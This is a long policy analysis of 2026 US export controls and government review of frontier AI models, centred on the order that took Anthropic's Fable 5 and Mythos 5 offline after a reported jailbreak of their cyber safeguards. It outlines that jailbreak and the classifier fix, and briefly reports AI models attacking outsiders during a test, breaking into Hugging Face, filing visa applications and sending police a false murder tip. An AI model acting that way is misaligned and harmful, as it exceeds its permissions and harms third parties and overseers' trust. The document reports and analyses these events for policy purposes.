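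Employees may also obtain controlled information by prompting a model, especially an internal version, which can be more capable than public ones and lack their safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. An AI company's plan would include logging the use of internal models, screening staff and limiting access to sensitive systems.

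BIS has little power over a model's weights once a developer has published them, because published weights are outside the EAR and a letter cannot require an EAR licence for them. BIS could partly reverse this exclusion. It already controls some published encryption software, and files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. A similar exception for weights would raise free-speech objections and come too late for copies already downloaded. Some downloadable models have licence terms that limit their use or redistribution, so one could argue that they are not "published" in the EAR's sense.

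### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

When BIS did act on remote access, it regulated access to chips. Under the cloud opinions, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. According to the press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and its aim is to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

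An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies, namely those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides each application on its merits. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

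"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators that link data centres to work as one must count the chips in all of them together.

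A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and those that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This requirement doesn't apply to shipments to American-owned companies in those countries if the shipments are reported.

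The rule governs computing power because it controls chips. BIS made permission to supply a chip depend on who will use it, but did not declare that renting a computer is an export. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing BIS's older position without entirely overturning it (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). A British tester who uses Claude on servers in Virginia is unaffected, because no chip leaves the country and Britain is not under an arms embargo. Even a Chinese company's use of an American model on American servers falls outside the rule, though other restrictions may apply.

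The law is less clear when an American model runs on chips abroad. The rule covers indirect access to computing power, and BIS is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. A data centre in Singapore might therefore need a licence to run an American model for a Chinese company on a very large scale. The licence would still be for the chips, and the data centre could serve the same model to that company without one if it stayed below the threshold.

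BIS could try to extend the rule's reasoning to models. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, and the new rule applies this to chips when a data centre starts serving different customers. If a developer's cloud partner held a model's weights in Ireland, BIS might argue that giving new customers access to the model was a transfer of the weights. BIS would first need a licence requirement for weights, and the November rule has just removed the one that existed on paper.

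## What happened when the US barred foreigners from two Anthropic models?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off that evening for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June Commerce let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

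Much of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from unnamed officials, unnamed people close to Anthropic, and the company's own posts. These accounts conflict on what the government asked for and how dangerous the problem was.

### Four days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Several people quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had also told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI security.

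Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. They then quarrelled over Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. If the Post's reporting is right, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order.

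Amazon's researchers found that jailbreak within days of the launch and reported it to Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else, and that he told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

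Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They say they heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false". A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request. He took part in three calls with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was specific and less dangerous than a technique that removed all the safeguards. The officials were not persuaded, and one said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

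David Sacks, a Trump adviser who previously ran the administration's AI policy, says the government asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes. A demand to fix or withdraw the model in that time was in practice a demand to withdraw it, which Anthropic did not do until the letter came.

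According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". Even by this account, the government spent less than a working day trying to persuade Anthropic.

### What the letter required

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm in Washington. Commerce did not make it public, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, gives the main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models. Commerce grants such a license for a particular application. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located"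 and expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

Anthropic's announcement, and most of the press, spoke of "foreign nationals". Lutnick's term, "foreign person", covers a different group.

| User | Foreign national? | Foreign person? | Did the letter apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German engineer in San Francisco on a work visa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
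| German engineer in San Francisco with permanent residence | Yes | No | No |
| British government laboratory | No, it is an organisation | Yes | Yes |
| American working in Paris | No | No | Yes, because of the words "any destination", if using a hosted model is an export |

Anthropic's wording therefore included some people whom the letter did not cover, and omitted organisations and Americans abroad. Commerce was also inconsistent, since Lutnick's second letter, two weeks later, referred to "foreign national employees".

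The first letter had two legal grounds. One was the Export Control Reform Act's section on interim controls for emerging technology, which the Commerce Department had never used before, an export control expert told Reuters. The other was a rule that lets BIS send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skill gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

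Lutnick also gave no facts connecting the models to military intelligence, as Harvard Law Review points out. Anthropic complained that the letter "did not provide specific details" of the concern. To justify restricting a British laboratory or a Canadian law firm, Commerce would have had to argue that access anywhere abroad could help Chinese or Russian intelligence. Both legal grounds also depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier published opinions.

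### Why Americans lost access too

Under the letter, Americans in the United States could still use both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also applied to foreigners inside the country, and many American business customers employ foreigners. Anthropic had both models offline by 10 pm. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

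Strictly speaking, the shutdown for Americans was Anthropic's decision. The company could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 running for a few American organisations willing to vouch for each user. That would have been hard to arrange in an evening, and it would not have helped users of Fable 5, a consumer product that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, unless they were permanent residents or protected refugees. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban was probably too short to show whether he was right.

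Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported on the first night that the order applied to foreign governments as well as foreign customers. The order was prompted by a hole in Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which AISI was still testing for such holes. AISI would have needed a licence to continue. It had access to Mythos 5 again by late July, when the model attacked outsiders during one of AISI's tests.

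### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what Amazon found, though it had an incentive to play the findings down. According to its 30 June post, the researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

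It attributed the breach to the classifiers' safety margin, the probably harmless requests that they block as a precaution. In its view, Amazon had bypassed blocks within this margin, which was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and had got the model to do only routine defensive work.

Officials described a much worse problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. The government has not published tests to support either statement.

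Anthropic's retest is good evidence about the particular flaws Amazon reported but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that reveals easy flaws in one test might reveal harder ones in another. AISI's partial success against the same safeguards is some evidence against the company's view that all the jailbreaks reported by 30 June were minor. That result was public from launch day, so the government could have known without Amazon's report that the safeguards were imperfect.

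During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to the company, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't tell how much less useful the model became.

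The fix may also add little protection. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do everything in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's own retest. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was harmless, the fix mainly changed which of its models answers these requests.

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of CAISI's view, and Anthropic does not say when the tests took place. The account is still awkward for the government because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pointed to CAISI when members of Congress asked him who had analysed the risk.

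### The approved list

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington over the weekend after the shutdown and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Talks continued, and Amodei took a hands-off role while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. This arrangement helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

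On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that he had determined "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

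The annex named more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in the month, so the list restored access for only part of the programme and for none of its foreign members. Foreign employees of the named institutions could use the model.

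The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Commerce had released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted a classifier. But it left Anthropic's foreign employees free to work on Mythos 5 but still formally barred from Fable 5, the safer product built on the same model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request.

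### The terms of release

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but its foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 because the company was coordinating with the government on restoring their access.

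Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government at the same time:

- Before broad release, it will give chosen government bodies earlier and wider access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. They can test the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working alongside them.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and send its threat reports before publishing them.
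- It will set up teams to work on security research that the government considers a priority, and provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic was already doing some of this, having worked with US testers for nearly two years. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases", but neither side has published an agreement that makes the four promises binding. The early access goes to American agencies. Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but it promised nothing to foreign testers.

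The company also proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts | Low by Anthropic's account, high by officials' |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack | Low by Anthropic's account, high by officials' |
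| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skill and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Neither side has published enough to tell |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known | Unclear, though officials say five other companies also found a workaround |

Anthropic planned to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using against power grids or banks, it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also opened a public scheme for reporting jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

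A common scale would not have settled the June dispute by itself, because the two sides disagreed about the facts that determine the first two scores. Someone both sides trusted would have had to test the jailbreak before the deadline. The proposal also does not specify a score at which a government should step in.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had employees in Canada, said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform". Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which makes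 this a strong claim.

Legion argued that the order exceeded every statute that might support it, and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which the law on economic sanctions protects. The company's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on its arguments. Commerce could use the same theory again, and a company challenging it would have to start from the beginning.

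Four House members, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked twelve questions, including what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

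According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House hearing in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said that is-informed letters do not need the review that licence applications get. This answers only half of the members' question, because Commerce had also relied on its power over emerging technology, and the procedure they asked about applies to that power.

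Kessler, the head of BIS, said other developers now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. The possibility of such limits makes it hard to call the process voluntary. Kessler also called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

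### Was the order justified?

Many critics accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis at least plausible, but objected to a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed facts and personal conflicts. He wanted Congress to write standards and a procedure. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the process would have been wrong even if the government's technical case was sound, because the government took one technology company's word over another's.

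William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls at the Commerce Department, makes a different objection in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He says overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, as they did with satellites, encryption and chips. But he doesn't think loose controls work either, and he doubts any technical fix for jailbreaks will be permanent.

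Some people suspected a vendetta. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The limited release of GPT-5.6 partly supports him, because it shows that the administration was also worried about OpenAI's model. But Anthropic received an order after its launch, rather than a request beforehand as OpenAI did.

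The strongest argument for the order is based on what officials knew on 12 June. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos-level hacking skill was too dangerous for general release. Then Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic failed, reported a way past the safeguards, and officials believed the NSA's check had confirmed it. A mistaken order would deprive customers of a new product for a few weeks, but attackers could keep any exploits they obtained during a mistaken delay. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if companies describe their products as munitions, a government will eventually believe them.

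This argument is a better reason to act quickly than to keep an order in place for 18 days, because a competent tester could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models in far less time. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, also told Lutnick that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. An official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, but the shutdown also took away one of the best tools for hardening other systems.

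Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, also thought the security problem was real and the response chaotic. In an interview for *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), he said he did not know whether the jailbreak had to be fixed within half a day or there was more time to talk. He found it "insane" that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still allowed the chips used to make such models to go to China.

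Another article from IAPP suggests that the government targeted foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, rather than to cut off Europe. The ultimatum supports this reading, since officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. The order was also flawed, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for every American, including criminals, with the jailbreak unfixed. A developer that can verify its users' nationality could comply with a similar letter by excluding only foreigners, so foreign safety testers would lose access while the model stayed on sale in the United States.

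## How does the US government review new models and decide who sees them first?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. The order invites developers to let the US government examine their most capable models before other outsiders get them. Participation is formally voluntary, because an executive order directs federal agencies and can't usually impose duties on private companies by itself.

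### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence. It gave them 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test models' cyber abilities and to choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

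A participating developer first asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The two then choose "trusted partners" together, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

In the order, the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Release to the partners can come much earlier. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP.

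There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Published questions could leak into training data and would show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most. But because the benchmark is secret, a developer can't measure its own model against the threshold and learns only as much about the results as the agencies think appropriate. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as NIST.

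The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and can't take much outside work. This would take extra time, and the centres the paper names would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because they already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

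The NSA may end up doing most of the technical work anyway. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The White House has proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million. The order also provides no new money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

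The government wants to use these models as well as review them. Three days after the order, the president issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model under review, but leaves the details to a later framework. It is unclear from public documents whether the NSA could use a model during those 30 days to look for flaws in foreign computer systems.

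Section 3 of the order, which sets up the review, ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limits only what officials can do under Section 3. A later section expressly preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce relied on such powers when it wrote to Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so if a 30-day review ran for 60 days, the developer could not sue under the order to end it.

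### Where this leaves CAISI

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was already examining models before release. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

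The executive order issued four weeks later never mentions CAISI and gives it no role of its own, although the three lead agencies consult the commerce secretary through NIST, which CAISI is part of. In October the administration set up an AI task force, and none of the leaders Axios named came from the Commerce Department.

CAISI seems to have lost more authority than work. It tested Fable 5's safeguards for Anthropic and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July. Its agreements also appear to be broader than the order, whose benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might never become a covered frontier model, but CAISI could still test it.

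The shift matters to foreign testers because CAISI is AISI's American partner. The NSA has a much older partnership with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, but that partnership exists to share intelligence, and AISI is part of the British science department. Good relations with CAISI therefore may not help a British tester much when the NSA makes the decision.

### GPT-5.6 and the first requests

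The government began asking for changes to releases before the order's framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this limit, and described the group as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports these statements.

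Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the administration would decide who got the model at first. OpenAI described a weaker role for the government, since a company can share a list without seeking approval. The distinction matters only if officials object to a name and the company wants to keep it. A similar dispute had already arisen over the names Anthropic reportedly added to its Mythos list.

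On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. The restricted period, which began on 26 June, had lasted only 13 days, but OpenAI could not have known that at the start because no public rule set a deadline or a test that the model had to pass.

Google announced on 21 July that it had also given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. At least three leading developers had therefore shown the government models before release by the time officials finished the framework.

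### The secret framework

On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Industry had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that this time officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies had to work largely from memory. The White House had no plans to publish it.

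What outsiders know comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself, and has state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- Models under review stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
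- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Developers should submit a model that is as close as possible to the version they will release.

One person who spoke to Axios summed up the definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". A loose definition has some advantages, since a fixed one would soon be out of date. But a company unsure whether its model is covered has to ask, and asking involves the government in the release even if the model turns out not to be covered.

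The request for near-final models avoids the uncertainty AISI faces when it tests early checkpoints, but it leaves the developer less time to fix anything the government finds. The reports do not make clear whether testing in the high-security environments means the government holds copies of the weights or uses models on the developers' machines. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers, an objection American officials could also raise to foreign testers.

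The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them once they are released (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Politico). The exemption is practical because the best open models are Chinese, their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, and a review would mostly slow down their American competitors. Open models have also lagged several months behind closed ones in cyber ability. But in one respect, open models need review before release more than closed ones do. Nobody can recall published weights, so a later review could not prevent harm.

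People who disagree about much else criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire, who had found the June order chaotic, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reported that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the meeting might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). This objection is stronger than the general case for openness because the secrecy could defeat the framework's own purpose. The White House could have published the procedure while keeping the benchmark classified.

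In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to release the White House's framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed the next day that he had not, and the framework was still secret in mid-October.

### Who is a trusted partner?

The order sets no criteria for trusted partners. By September, membership had become "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, which described widespread confusion about the programme. A bank that gets a new model weeks ahead of its competitors can find and fix flaws in its software sooner. It can also try a product that its competitors can't buy yet, so even a company with little interest in cyber defence has a reason to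 join.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for early access based on what an organisation does. The operator of a regional power grid, for example, could then check whether it qualifies and object if officials rejected it without giving a reason. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect, though officials would still have to judge each applicant's security. Foreign applicants, who currently can't tell whether their nationality rules them out, would also benefit.

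### Does the framework bar foreign governments?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 13 October, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Nobody outside the process has been able to answer with confidence. In August, Axios had raised a related question, whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Its reporters asked the EU, which declined to comment, and the British government, which did not reply (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

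The order contains no nationality rule. It describes early access as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, without specifying whose. A foreign electric utility or cyber agency could fit that description. A testing institute such as AISI fits less well, because it would use early access to evaluate the model rather than to defend a network.

The timing of access is also unclear. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order implies that it should wait until the US government has had access. If it doesn't, the order does not mention it, and developers could argue that they may show AISI a model at any time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the order as giving the US government an exclusive first look, and raises the concern that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open political debate.

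A blanket ban on foreign access looks unlikely, at least in the framework's first weeks. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, sometime between late July and early September, so probably after officials had finished the framework. Either the framework did not forbid this, OpenAI had permission, or nobody enforced the rule. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 by September, though after release.

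In the autumn, the White House asked developers to withhold unreleased models from British testers. This is weak evidence that the framework did not already bar such sharing, since officials would have had less need to ask if it had. But they may have been reminding companies of an existing term. Only the framework's text could settle this, and the companies that know the terms have not published them.

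### An accord, a reporting duty and auditors

The August framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, even though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. The administration changed course on 29 September, when Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

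Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its first public test came on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems. One had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

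The Force responded that every AI company must immediately disclose incidents involving its models and repair the harm. It called this duty "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). But its statement cited no law, did not define an incident, and set no penalty. It referred to the accord, which suggests that the duty rests partly on promises the companies had made ten days earlier, so a company that never signed could reasonably ask why it was bound.

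The duty to disclose immediately closes only part of the gap for foreign testing, because a developer can't disclose what it doesn't yet know. AISI took six days to report to OpenAI in July. The Force has no authority over a British institute, but a developer could make prompt notice a condition of access in its contract.

In November the Force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This makes sense because the reporting duty carries no penalty, and companies have little reason to report incidents if each report could lead to an investigation. Federal leniency would not protect a company from a state lawsuit like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

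The accord now has deadlines. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the White House says the companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. Control standards and board reviews are due in January. Auditors may find problems that a 30-day government review misses, because they can stay longer. But the companies will choose and presumably pay them, which gives auditors some reason to be lenient.

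### Is this licensing in all but name?

Conner's article for the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". He argues that the president now in effect sets the standards and decides who gets a model early and when the public may have it, though no single step amounts to a licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually disagrees with Conner's on regulation, also told Semafor that the administration was creating "de facto licensing".

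The White House answers mainly by pointing to the order's text, which disclaims any licensing requirement. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP. Some lawyers read the order similarly. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) advised clients that the framework uses incentives to encourage participation and does not require government approval for release.

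| Arrangement | What it asks of a developer | Stated penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
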